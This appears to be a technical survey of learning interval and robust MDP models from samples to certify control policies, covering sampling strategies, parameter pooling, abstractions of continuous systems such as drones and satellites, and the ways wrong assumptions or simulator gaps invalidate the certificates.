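Much of the effort in optimistic sampling goes into showing that other actions are worse. A designer who has only a fixed number of runs may prefer a good policy with a high lower bound on its performance to a proof that no better policy exists. Baier and colleagues test two ways of shifting this effort in a grey-box setting.

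One way to guide sampling is to take the action with the highest lower bound. The sampler then returns to actions that have already worked and narrows the intervals there. It takes a random action 10% of the time to avoid settling on the first actions that work. In the robot example, after 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the bridge's lower bound of 0.848 is higher than the corridor's 0.80, so a sampler without random actions would keep crossing the bridge and never collect the samples that show the corridor is better.

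Action scoping permanently removes actions that look poor. The conservative rule removes an action if its upper bound is below the lower bound of the best action. The eager rule removes it if its estimated value, computed from the observed frequencies, is below that lower bound. A separate parameter sets the confidence level of the bounds used in both rules.

The experiments ran for 50 episodes and updated the bounds and the sampling policy after each one. In the main racetrack experiment, a vehicle had to reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall while random noise shifted its position. The small track has 158 states and 1,377 pairs, and the best policy succeeds with probability 0.49. Each sampler had 940 runs per episode, or 47,000 in all. The results are averages over ten repetitions.

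With optimistic sampling, the policy with the highest lower bound had bounds of 0.29 and 0.75. With lower-bound sampling, they were 0.33 and 0.53. The lower bound rose only a little, but the gap between the bounds shrank by more than half. However, lower-bound sampling revealed less about other policies, and the upper bound on what any policy can achieve was 0.95, compared with 0.75 under optimistic sampling. Part of the difference arises because the track is symmetric, with equally good upper and lower paths, and optimistic sampling explored both.

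The second experiment had 100 actions, each a biased coin with a success probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and 5,050 runs. Spread evenly, these would give each action about 50 samples and a Hoeffding half-width of 0.29, so the floor for the best action would be around 0.46. Guided sampling did much better:

| Sampling rule | Bounds, no scoping | Bounds, eager scoping |
|---|---|---|
| Highest upper bound | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
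| Highest lower bound | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.69 to 0.75 |

Scoping made more difference here than the choice of sampling rule. The lower bound stays valid because removing actions only restricts the policy, and the final intervals still use the full confidence level. The upper bound may no longer hold for the original model, since it covers only the remaining actions. In this experiment, the conservative rule never removed the best action. The eager rule sometimes did, but the best remaining action was still worth at least 0.739 on average, compared with 0.75 for the best action overall.

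Lower-bound sampling does badly when the outcome of some action is certain, because that action gets a high lower bound after very few samples. In a betting game with favourable odds and an optimal value of 17.55, its best floor was 11.46, while optimistic sampling reached 13.17. On a racetrack with 12,913 states, lower-bound sampling had the better floor without scoping (0.41 against 0.28), but optimistic sampling with the conservative rule reached 0.61.

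This paper is one of the six that Kueffner and colleagues criticise for using the whole of δ again in every round, so the stated confidence in these floors has no proof.

### A data set that cannot grow

Sometimes the designer has only a log of past runs and no access to the system, so guided sampling is impossible. If a state-action pair never occurs in the log, the worst-case model can assign all of that pair's probability to the worst possible successor.

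How much this lowers the floor depends on the policy. If the policy never uses the pair, its floor is unaffected. If it uses the pair in at most 5% of runs, whatever the other probabilities are, the floor drops by at most 0.05 compared with full knowledge of that pair. If every run passes through the pair and the stairwell is a possible successor, the floor is 0. Knowing the support can help, since a designer who knows that the action leads only to one of two safe cells can limit the worst case to those cells. Because unsampled pairs can lower the floor, a robust policy computed from the log tends to stay close to what the log covers.

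Another approach is to give up the absolute floor and ask only that the new policy be no worse than the old one. This is safe policy improvement. The log comes from a known policy, called the behaviour policy, and the guarantee is

Pr(value of new policy ≥ value of behaviour policy − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is a loss that the designer is prepared to accept. One well-known method sets a threshold on the number of samples. For pairs above it, the program may choose freely, using the frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. For pairs below it, the new policy must take the action exactly as often as the behaviour policy does in that state.

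Suppose the threshold is 200 and the log contains 1,000 trips, 950 through the corridor and 50 over the bridge. The new policy must keep crossing the bridge on 5% of trips, even if all 50 crossings succeeded. If 300 of the trips had used the bridge, the program could compare the two routes and move all the traffic to the better one. The new policy never uses an action that does not occur in the log.

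Proofs for this method have tended to require very many samples per state-action pair, particularly for pairs with many successors. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduce this number by rewriting the environment and the data in the proof so that every step has at most two outcomes. The program that computes the policy doesn't have to change.

Safe policy improvement bounds a new policy's value relative to the behaviour policy, while certification bounds the value itself. If the behaviour policy succeeds on 40% of trips, a new policy that succeeds on 39% meets the improvement guarantee with ζ = 0.01, even though 39% is too low to be considered safe. The designer can combine the two by counting the successes in the log to get a lower bound on the behaviour policy's value. If this bound is 0.88 and the improvement step loses at most 0.02, each with error probability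 δ/2, then the new policy has a value of at least 0.86 with confidence 1 − δ.

### One parameter behind many transitions

So far, the designer has learned nothing about one corridor cell from samples of another. If all ten cells have the same floor and the robot uses the same motor in each, they may share a single pass probability θ. The designer can then pool the counts and compute one interval for θ.

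Pooling the ten cells, each with 990 passes in 1,000 samples, gives 9,900 passes in 10,000 attempts. Only two unknown probabilities remain, θ and the bridge's, so each gets δ/2. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for θ is 0.9875, so the lower bound for the corridor is 0.9875¹⁰ ≈ 0.882, compared with 0.80 without pooling. Merging the corridor into one action gave almost the same bound, 0.881, but the pooled interval can also be used for corridors of any other length or with choices along the way.

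Schnitzer and colleagues describe the general rule for parametric MDPs, which label each transition with an expression in unknown parameters, such as θ or 1 − θ. Transitions with the same expression share one pooled interval, and the designer divides δ among the distinct non-constant expressions. If two successors of the same state-action pair have the same expression, the model needs an extra intermediate state, because the two outcomes are mutually exclusive and so are not independent trials.

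Pooling needs more care when the samples come from runs. Schnitzer and colleagues treat the pooled successes as binomial, with the pooled number of trials as the sample size. But a robot that falls in the third cell makes no attempt at the fourth, so in a fixed number of corridor runs, the number of pooled attempts depends on the number of falls. Without pooling, this problem does not arise, because the number of attempts at a cell depends only on outcomes in earlier cells, which are counted separately. The effect is probably small after many runs, and either a confidence sequence or using only the first N pooled attempts, with N fixed in advance, removes it.

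### From intervals to a region of parameters

Pooling requires identical expressions. Often the probabilities are different but depend on the same few unknowns. In the Mars-rover example of Schnitzer and colleagues, a controller talks to the rover over two unreliable satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known coefficients that depend on the position. An interval [l, u] for that probability becomes a constraint on the reliabilities:

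l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

In their drawing of the example, the same expression labels two transitions, with learned intervals [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Both must contain the true probability, so it lies in [0.3, 0.4]. The paper leaves the coefficients as symbols. For illustration, suppose that both are ½ at this position, which gives

0.6 ≤ θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 0.8

Suppose also that at another position only the first channel works, and the learned interval there is [0.3, 0.6], so 0.3 ≤ θ₁ ≤ 0.6. Together, the constraints confine (θ₁, θ₂) to a parallelogram with corners (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.2).

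The shared parameters also bound the probability at a third position, which has coefficients 0.2 and 0.8 and which the rover has never visited. A linear expression has its extremes at corners, and 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ equals 0.30, 0.46, 0.12 and 0.28 at the four corners, so the probability lies between 0.12 and 0.46. An ordinary interval model would allow any probability from 0 to 1 there.

The confidence is still 1 − δ, because the true parameters satisfy every constraint whenever all the learned intervals contain the true values, and the remaining steps are only algebra.

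### Relaxations that a program can solve

The region links the probabilities in different states, so the resulting model is not rectangular and is hard to solve. Schnitzer and colleagues replace the linked set with larger sets that are easier to solve. A larger set gives nature more choices, so the floor can only fall and remains valid. They compare three:

- **Pair by pair.** Nature may pick a different point of the region for each state–action pair. Each update then requires a small linear program for every pair, or a check of every corner if the program has listed them beforehand.
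- **Expression by expression.** The program finds the smallest and largest value of each expression over the region, as in the third rover position. This takes two linear programs per expression, once, and produces an ordinary interval MDP.
- **Parameter by parameter.** The program finds the range of each parameter and computes the intervals from those ranges. This takes only two linear programs per parameter, but it loses the links between parameters.

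In the rover example, the parameter ranges are [0.3, 0.6] and [0, 0.5], which allow any probability from 0.15 to 0.55 at the first position, although the data had already confined it to [0.3, 0.4]. Parameter ranges can thus give looser bounds than no projection, unless the program intersects them with the original intervals. For actions with two outcomes, the pair-by-pair and expression-by-expression sets are identical, since one number determines the whole distribution.

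Some models contain products of parameters, for example when a glider must resist two independent currents. The program replaces each product xy with a new variable z and confines z by four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes. If x and y both lie in [0.8, 1] and x = y = 0.9, the inequalities allow z between 0.80 and 0.82, while the true product is 0.81. Narrower ranges for x and y make the inequalities tighter, so the program alternates between narrowing the ranges and rebuilding the inequalities.

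To compare the sets, Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 runs with random actions from each of 18 model instances and computed bounds on the value of the truly optimal policy, at confidence 0.999. All four methods used the same data, and the baseline already pooled identical expressions. The table gives the bounds and the total running time for five instances, with a limit of two hours:

| Model (states) | Pooled intervals | By parameter | By expression | By pair |
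|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (294,458) | 0.628–0.920, 688 s | 0.550–0.928, 878 s | 0.754–0.850, 883 s | 0.769–0.838, 4,464 s |
| Mars rover (191,868) | 0–0.797, 92 s | 0.177–0.833, 137 s | 0.488–0.515, 115 s | over 2 h |
| Betting game (93,825) | 17.5–263, 25 s | 56.5–65.5, 38 s | 56.5–65.5, 53 s | 56.5–65.5, 38 s |
| Customer engagement (1,994) | 38.4–49.3, 5 s | 16.6–5,422, 4 s | 39.8–45.0, 1 s | 39.8–45.0, 2 s |
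| Two betting games (151,556) | 13–110, 21 s | 25.4–31.7, 666 s | over 2 h | over 2 h |

The aircraft and the rover have to reach a goal safely, so their values are the probabilities of doing so. The value is expected winnings in the betting games and expected cost in the engagement model, where the guarantee is the upper end of the interval.

Projecting by expression is the best general choice. On the aircraft model it took 28% longer than the baseline and made the bounds a third as wide. Since widths shrink like 1/√N, the baseline would need roughly nine times the data to match it. On the rover it raised the lower bound from a useless 0 to 0.488, probably because runs with random actions rarely reached the distant parts of the grid and the shared parameters made up for the missing data. Projecting by pair was only slightly tighter on the aircraft and took five times as long.

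The method fails when there are too many expressions. The last model has 185,209, which take about 370,000 linear programs, whereas projecting by parameter takes six because the model has only three parameters. Projecting by parameter did well on that model but very badly on the engagement model, because that model's five parameters are weights that sum to 1 and giving each one a separate range drops that constraint.

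The paper's results for a glider on a 51 × 47 grid are unreliable. It reports bounds of 62.3 and 20,001 for the pooled intervals and 58.8 and 59.1 for the narrower sets. The pooled set contains the narrower ones, so its bounds should enclose theirs, but 62.3 is higher than both of theirs. The appendix gives 67.9 and 68.1 for the same instance under the pair-by-pair method, which suggests that the results come from different versions of the model.

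When the sampler also used the model to choose its actions, projecting by pair reached the same guarantee with up to ten times fewer runs than the pooled intervals. In this setting, the narrower sets also let the sampler rule out unpromising actions sooner.

### Systems made of independent parts

Shared structure can also come from components that don't affect each other. Suppose four robots work in separate corridors, each with 10 possible positions. Together they have 10,000 joint states, and a model that ignores the structure needs a separate distribution for each joint state and action. A factored model needs one small distribution per robot and position, or 40 in all for a fixed policy. Each joint step also provides one sample for every robot. With equal coverage, the factored model therefore needs about 1,000 times fewer steps to get the same number of samples per distribution, and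 this ratio grows tenfold with each added robot.

The worst case is harder to compute. The probability of a joint outcome is the product of the robots' probabilities, so nature's choices for different robots are multiplied together and the problem is not linear. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), by the same three authors, reformulates it as linear programs that a computer can solve efficiently. The paper reports large gains in sample efficiency and tighter guarantees than methods that ignore the factors.

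### When the assumed structure is false

All these reductions in sample size depend on the designer's prior knowledge. If that knowledge is wrong, the certificate can be false whatever the value of δ, just as it can when the support is wrongly assumed.

Suppose the designer assumes that all ten corridor cells are alike and collects 10,000 samples from the first cell only, because it is closest to the charger. The pass probability there is 0.999, and with 10 falls among the samples, the pooled lower bound for the whole corridor is 0.98. If the other nine cells have a worn floor and a pass probability of 0.98, the corridor's true value is 0.83. More samples from the first cell would only raise the incorrect bound.

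Factored models typically go wrong by treating failures with a common cause as independent. Suppose two robots each fail on 1% of trips. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of trips, so a designer who assumes independence could certify a probability close to 0.9999 that at least one arrives. If the failures instead come from power cuts that stop both robots, the true probability is 0.99, and the designer has underestimated the risk by a factor of about 100.

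Parameter regions offer a partial check on the assumed structure. If the learned intervals contradict each other, no parameters satisfy all the constraints and the region is empty. In the rover example, this would happen if the interval for θ₁ were [0.9, 1], since the sum of the two reliabilities is at most 0.8. If the structure is correct, the region is empty with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence that the structure is wrong.

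A non-empty region proves much less. The check can only compare positions that have data, and with few samples the constraints are too loose to conflict. The program also pools identical expressions before it builds the region, so a corridor with a single parameter θ always yields a non-empty region, however much the cells differ. To test whether the cells share θ, the designer has to compute a separate interval for each cell and see whether the intervals overlap. In the worn corridor, 1,000 samples from any one of the other cells would usually have been enough to reveal the mistake.

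When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend using the original intervals instead. This is safe only if those intervals are unpooled. Their baseline pools identical expressions, so it relies on part of the structure that the data have just contradicted.

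## Continuous systems turned into interval models

A robot or drone whose position and velocity can take any value almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting transitions state by state would give nearly every state a count of 0 or 1. The standard remedy is to divide the space into finitely many regions, treat each region as one state of an interval MDP, and estimate how likely the system is to land in each region.

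### Regions and target points

Badings, Abate and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, do this for linear systems with known dynamics and unknown noise. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + q + w

where x is the current state, u is the control input, q is a known drift and w is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. The designer knows A, B and q. About w, the designer knows only that each draw is independent and comes from the same distribution.

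An action in the finite model is a target point d, usually the centre of a region. When the policy picks d, the controller computes the input that would take the system exactly there without noise, so with noise w the system lands at d + w. The action is available in a region only if, without noise, the system can reach d from every point in the region within the input limits. All points in a region therefore have the same transition probabilities, and a policy has the same value in the finite model as in the continuous system.

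Many other methods of dividing up a continuous system introduce a small error at each step. These errors add up, so the bounds become useless when a property has no time limit. This method introduces no such error. In a heating problem with 383 states, the lower bound for a limit of 16 steps was almost the same as the lower bound without a limit, which took 3.4 seconds to compute.

The edges of the goal and the obstacles must lie on borders between regions. One extra state stands for everything outside the mapped area, and entering it counts as failure. The controller must also be able to set every coordinate independently in a single step. A drone's thrust cannot do this for position and velocity, so the method treats two steps as one. The method then checks for obstacles only at every second step, so the certificate does not rule out a collision in between.

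### From noise samples to intervals

The designer collects N samples of the disturbance from a simulator, experiments or old logs. Each sample is the difference between the predicted and the actual landing point. Adding an action's target d to each sample gives N possible landing points for that action. The same samples work for every action, because only the target changes.

In an example from the 2022 paper, N = 100 and each interval may fail with probability β = 0.01. The last column shows the Clopper–Pearson interval for the same counts and the same β:

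| Region | Landings | Published interval | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | [0.174, 0.538] | [0.22, 0.47] |
| 2 | 18 | [0.063, 0.363] | [0.09, 0.30] |
| 3 | 42 | [0.239, 0.617] | [0.29, 0.55] |

The published intervals come from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation problems whose constraints are random samples. Badings and colleagues shrink or enlarge a region around its centre until it contains all but m of the landing points. For any m fixed in advance, the theory gives the exact distribution of the probability of landing outside the resized region. If m is the number of points that missed the original region, the resized region fits inside the original and gives a lower bound on the probability of landing there, and if m is one less, the resized region contains the original and gives an upper bound.

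The designer learns m, the number of points that missed the region, only from the data, so the proof covers all N possible values of m and divides β among them. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the result is the Clopper–Pearson formula with β/N in place of β, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), the extended journal version, Badings, Romao and colleagues found Hoeffding's interval slightly narrower than theirs for frequencies near ½. The division of β explains this, because a Clopper–Pearson interval with the full β is never wider than Hoeffding's.

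### Regions where no sample lands

If no sample lands in a region, both versions of the method set the probability of landing there to 0. They infer the support from the samples without a known p_min, so a collision caused by a rare gust may be impossible in the model.

The leftover rule of Ashok and colleagues avoids the assumption, but it would be very conservative here. With 3,200 samples, an action in the drone model below has about 19 observed successors on average. If they were equally likely, their lower bounds would sum to only about 0.68, so the worst case could put the remaining third of the probability on an obstacle at every step. A designer who knows the largest possible gust could instead rule out distant regions as successors.

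### A drone in turbulence

In the main experiment of both papers, a drone had to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. Its state had six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, and the disturbances came from a standard non-Gaussian gust model. The grid had 25,515 regions. The program started with 25 samples and doubled the number until the certified probability reached 0.75 or the sample size reached 12,800.

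The certified success rate reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples. The model then had about 24 million transitions and took between five and six minutes to build and solve. In 10,000 simulated missions per policy, the observed success rate was always above the certified one. For comparison, Badings and colleagues built an ordinary MDP from the observed frequencies, which predicted much higher success rates than its policies achieved in simulation, especially when it had few samples. The drone took a short, narrow passage in weak turbulence and a longer, safer route in strong turbulence.

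The drone experiment does not support a confidence level for the whole certificate. It used β = 0.01 for each interval, and the journal version's theorem multiplies β by the number of distinct intervals, which could be up to 651 million for this grid. An overall confidence of 0.95 would require β ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 2.4 times as many samples for intervals of the same width. The doubling scheme also uses the full δ in every round, which is why Kueffner and colleagues list the journal paper among those with faulty proofs. In this experiment, dividing β by ten fixes this problem, because the program can run at most ten rounds with sample sizes planned in advance.

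The journal paper's second experiment, in which one satellite docks with another while avoiding a third, handles the error budget better. It uses a uniform grid of 158,125 regions, where the probability of landing in a region depends only on the region's position relative to the target, so only about 6.4 million intervals are distinct. With β = 7.86 × 10⁻⁹, the whole model is correct with confidence 0.95. From 3,200 samples, Badings and colleagues certified a success probability of 0.56, and the controller achieved 0.74 in simulation.

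A smaller docking problem with a four-dimensional state shows how this gap depends on the number of samples:

| Samples | Certified, normal noise | Simulated | Certified, ten times the variance | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Since the finite model reproduces the controller's behaviour exactly, the gap comes from the width of the intervals and nearly closes as samples accumulate.

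The certificate counts leaving the mapped area as a failure, so Badings and colleagues suggest improving the drone's performance in flight with a backup controller that steers it back into that area. Whatever this controller does, it cannot lower the probability of success, so the certified lower bound stays valid.

### Counting cautiously near an edge

So far each disturbance sample has led to one landing point. If the designer doesn't know the dynamics exactly, each sample leads to a set of possible landing points, which may lie only partly inside a region. The designer therefore keeps two counts to get a valid interval. The lower bound uses only the samples whose whole set lies inside the region, and the upper bound uses every sample whose set touches it.

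*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a drone whose mass could be between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. It treats the gusts as random and the mass as simply unknown, and the goal is a lower bound that holds for every mass in the range. The controller aims using a nominal mass, and the method adds the largest possible aiming errors to each landing point.

Suppose a drone hovers and applies a thrust that would bring a 1 kg drone to 1 m/s within one step. The same thrust brings a 1.25 kg drone to 0.8 m/s and a 0.75 kg drone to 1.33 m/s. A gust then adds between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s, with all values equally likely, and the target region runs from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. If the mass is known to be 1 kg, the drone always lands in the region. If the mass is only known to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, each gust gives a range of possible velocities. A gust of +0.3, for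 example, gives a range from 1.1 to 1.63 m/s, which is only partly inside the region. The whole range lies inside only for gusts between −0.3 and +0.17, which make up about 47% of the samples, but some part of it lies inside for every gust. Recording more gusts therefore brings the interval for the probability of landing in the region closer to [0.47, 1], but cannot narrow it further.

The lower bound of 0.47 is below what any single mass requires, because the count allows the mass to differ from gust to gust. The drone lands in the region with probability 0.67 if it weighs 0.75 kg and 0.80 if it weighs 1.25 kg.

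The method still needs only samples of the disturbance and a reliable range for each parameter. With the chosen confidence, the controller's probability of success is at least the certified lower bound for all parameter values within these ranges. This guarantee does not hold if a parameter, such as the mass, lies outside its range.

### Disturbances that do more than add

In a linear system with added noise, one set of disturbance samples can be reused for every target. This doesn't work when the effect of a disturbance depends on what the system is doing. If a car's heading is off by 0.1 radians, it ends up about 0.2 m to the side after driving 2 m, but only 0.05 m after driving half a metre. In such a system, the designer has to run every recorded disturbance through the known dynamics for each region and input, and compute everywhere the car could end up from that region.

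*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues for non-linear systems in which only the disturbance is unknown. The method produces a robust MDP with more general uncertainty sets than intervals. Like the methods for linear systems, it needs samples of the disturbance itself. These are hard to get when the designer cannot model the system. For example, a car's log shows where the car ended up, but not how much of the movement was due to the wind.

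### Unknown dynamics

Nazeri and colleagues drop this requirement. Their data are triples of a state, an input and the next state, which already includes the effect of the noise. Besides these, they need only a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how strongly the next state can depend on the current state and input. With a constant of 1, two cars that start 0.3 m apart and experience the same input and disturbance are at most 0.3 m apart at the next step.

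Suppose a recorded car started at 3.2 m and ended at 4.4 m. Under the same disturbance, a car that started anywhere between 3 and 4 m would have ended within 0.8 m of 4.4 m, because no start in that range is more than 0.8 m from 3.2 m. The designer therefore draws a box from 3.6 to 5.2 m. The sample counts toward a region's lower bound only if the whole box lies inside the region, and toward its upper bound if any part of the box overlaps the region. The true set of landing points always lies inside the box, so using the box can only widen the interval.

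The box in this example is wider than a region, so it can't lie inside one. With a constant of 1 or more, this happens for practically every sample, because a sample starts at least half a region away from one end of its region, which makes the box at least one region wide. Every lower bound is then 0, whatever the grid size and the amount of data. To avoid this, Nazeri and colleagues divide each region into smaller cells called voxels, choose an input for each voxel separately, and make each box only as wide as its voxel requires. The region's interval runs from the lowest lower bound among its voxels to the highest upper bound.

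They tested the method on a car that had to drive around two walls to a goal, with no time limit. The map had 12 × 12 regions with nine voxels each, and the inputs came from a list of 121 combinations of speed and steering angle. The data set held 200 million transitions, or about 1,275 for each voxel and input. Building the model took 72 minutes and solving it took less than a second. Without voxels the certified probabilities were vacuous, as the argument about box width predicts. With nine voxels per region, the controller drove 100 simulated trips, and Nazeri and colleagues judge it safe and robust. (The printed description of the unsafe area includes the goal, which is probably a misprint in the size of the map.)

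The stated overall confidence is at least 0.95, because each interval may fail with probability 0.05/10,000 and the model has 8,199 transitions. That count seems too small. Each transition's interval combines nine voxel intervals, and the program picks each voxel's input after looking at the data, so the failure probabilities should be summed over every input it could have picked. There are about 23 million combinations of voxel, input and next region. Dividing 0.05 among all of them would make the intervals about a quarter wider, so the flaw is easy to fix, but the stated 0.95 is not yet fully proved.

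Gaussian-process regression is another way to handle unknown dynamics. It predicts the outcome at a new point from measurements at nearby points and gives an error bar for the prediction. Jackson and colleagues used it to verify systems from data. Badings and colleagues class that work among methods for systems without random disturbances, but the error bar could serve the same purpose as the Lipschitz box when noise is present. The error bar shrinks as measurements accumulate, and it is a valid bound only if the unknown function is as smooth as the designer assumes.

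### Coarse regions and few samples

The certified lower bound can be too low because there are too few samples or because the regions are too coarse. Collecting more data helps only in the first case.

With known linear dynamics, coarse regions reduce the actions available to the policy. Suppose a robot on a track can move at most 1 m per step and the regions are 1 m long. A robot at 3 m would have to move 1.5 m to reach the centre of the next region at 4.5 m, so that action is unavailable throughout the region from 3 to 4 m, even though a robot at 3.8 m could carry it out. In the finite model, the robot can only aim at the centre of its own region and wait for the noise to push it out. It can advance 0.5 m per step with half-metre regions, 0.75 m with quarter-metre regions, and 0.9 m with regions of 0.1 m. Recording more disturbances doesn't change these distances.

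When the dynamics are unknown, the coarseness also widens the intervals. Suppose the robot's position changes by exactly the input plus a disturbance that is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 and +0.3 m, but the designer knows only that the Lipschitz constant is 1. For each voxel the program uses the input that sends the voxel's centre to the middle of a region 1 m long. For every split into three or more voxels, the robot then certainly lands in that region, and the true probability is 1. The table gives the lower bound that the boxes allow, once with unlimited data and once with 3,000 samples for the whole starting region, at the error share that Nazeri and colleagues used:

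| Voxels per region | Samples per voxel | Lower bound, unlimited data | Lower bound, 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 750 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 333 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 0.65 |

With one voxel, even unlimited data cannot raise the bound above 0. With 100 voxels, the boxes are small enough, but each voxel has only 30 samples. For a fixed number of samples, the best number of voxels is somewhere in between.

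### The number of regions

With r divisions along each of n dimensions, a grid has rⁿ regions. The satellite's grid used 11 and 23 divisions for two of the position coordinates but only 5 for each of the other four dimensions, and it already had 158,125 regions. Halving the width of its regions in all six dimensions would give about 10 million. The numbers of starting regions, actions and landing regions could each grow by a factor of 64, so the number of possible transitions could grow by a factor of 64³, or about 260,000.

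Memory is the first resource to run out. The satellite's model had 339 million transitions with 3,200 samples. With 20,000 samples it grew to 560 million, because more regions had received at least one landing, and the program exhausted its 64 GB of memory. For properties with a time limit, Badings and colleagues avoided this problem by working backwards one step at a time. At each step they merge all landing regions with similar certified probabilities and give the merged region the lowest of them. Grouping these probabilities into bins one percentage point wide leaves each action with at most 100 successors. The merged model certifies a slightly lower probability but remains sound. This method took about 20% longer on the smaller problem and also solved the larger one.

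Adding dimensions increases the number of samples needed far more when the dynamics are unknown. With known linear dynamics, one batch of noise samples serves every region, and a larger grid needs only a slightly larger batch. The six-dimensional drone needed 3,200 samples. With unknown dynamics, each pair of voxel and input needs its own samples, and the two-dimensional car used 200 million. At the car's resolution, a system with six state dimensions and three input dimensions would have 36⁶ voxels and 11³ inputs, and would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples.

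## Which environment the certificate covers

The proof that the intervals contain the true probabilities treats the outcomes of each state–action pair as independent draws from one fixed distribution. A certificate therefore covers the process that produced the samples, and only if the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, these probabilities stay the same during and after sampling, and the records identify the states and labels correctly. δ does not cover the risk that one of these conditions fails, just as it does not cover the risk of a wrongly assumed support.

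### Two situations in one state

A robot has to open a door and gets three pushes per run. On half of its runs the door is loose and each push opens it with probability 0.9, and on the other half the door is swollen and the probability is 0.1. The designer doesn't know this, and the model has a single state, "at the door".

If the designer records the first push in each of 10,000 runs, about half succeed. The Clopper–Pearson interval at δ = 0.05 is narrow, [0.49, 0.51], but neither door's success probability lies in it. The model's lower bound on the probability of getting through within three pushes is then 1 − 0.51³ ≈ 0.867. The true probability is 0.635, the average of 0.999 for the loose door and 0.271 for the swollen one.

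Recording every push doesn't help. Swollen doors take more pushes per run, so they make up a larger share of the data and the frequency falls to about 0.33. Even with unlimited data, the floor is still too high, at about 0.70. The merged state has no single success probability, so the estimate depends on how the designer collected the samples.

The designer can repair this model by adding the number of failed pushes to the state. The probability of success then falls from 0.5 on the first push to 0.18 on the second and 0.11 on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the door is swollen. The repaired model gives a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.635 that the door opens within three pushes. Comparing success rates after different histories is therefore a useful test, but it finds only the differences the designer thinks to look for.

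Merging can also lower the floor. If a whole corridor is equally likely to be dry or wet during a run, with pass probabilities of 0.99 and 0.89 per cell, the true probability of passing ten cells is 0.608, while the merged probability of 0.94 per cell gives 0.539. A designer who has overlooked the difference can't tell whether merging has raised or lowered the floor.

The usual statistical bounds can also fail when samples are collected online from merged states, because those samples may not be independent. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a counterexample and replaces the bounds with inequalities for weakly dependent samples. Its guarantees cover only merges of states that behave approximately alike. The region methods for continuous systems avoid the problem because each of their intervals covers every point in a region.

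### Wrong records

If a faulty sensor logs one fall in five as a pass, a corridor cell with a pass probability of 0.99 appears to have one of 0.992. With 10,000 samples per cell, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of crossing the corridor is 0.897, just below the true value of 0.904. With 100,000 samples per cell, the bound is 0.915, which exceeds the true value, so the certificate is false.

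Labels can be wrong even when the counts are correct. If "dock" covers a spot where the charging contacts don't meet, the lower bound on the probability of reaching "dock" may be correct, but the robot won't charge at that spot.

### Samples from a simulator

With simulator data, the true MDP in the guarantee is the simulator. To extend the guarantee to the real building, the designer needs a bound η on the difference between the simulated and the real probability of every transition. If the simulated probability lies in [l, u], the real one lies in

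[max(0, l − η), min(1, u + η)]

The confidence stays at 1 − δ, because the widening involves no further statistics. The table gives the resulting floors for the two routes, with Clopper–Pearson intervals and counts equal to their expected values:

| η | Corridor, 100,000 samples per pair | Corridor, unlimited data | Bridge, 100,000 samples per pair | Bridge, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
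| 0 | 0.896 | 0.904 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| 0.001 | 0.887 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.879 |
| 0.005 | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| 0.05 | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.827 | 0.830 |

The corridor loses η at each of its ten steps, so when η is above about 0.003, the bridge has the better lower bound, no matter how long the simulator runs.

The designer must also decide whether reality allows transitions that the simulator lacks. If it does, each may have a probability of up to η. A patrolling robot that cannot fall in the simulator could then fall with probability η at each step, so the lower bound on its probability of never falling would be 0.

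Simulator data cannot determine η. The simulator produces the same samples whether the real building matches it exactly or every real pass probability is 0.9, so no calculation on those samples can distinguish the two cases. The designer needs real measurements or physical knowledge to determine η.

Real measurements may make the simulator unnecessary. With the robot's error budget, confirming that a real cell's success probability is at least 0.985, when the true value is 0.99, takes about 4,400 real attempts. Doing this in each of the ten cells certifies the corridor at 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.860 without a simulator, the same floor that unlimited simulation gives when η = 0.005. A simulator reduces the number of real attempts needed only when measurements in a few places also bound the gap elsewhere.

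Smoothness can provide that link. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulation gap in the next state. The bound varies with the state and the input, covers the whole state space, and holds for each coordinate with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂. A designer who uses an estimated bound like this one also has to subtract its error probability from the certificate's confidence. The samples for the bound come from a simulator, so applying the result to a physical machine still takes real data.

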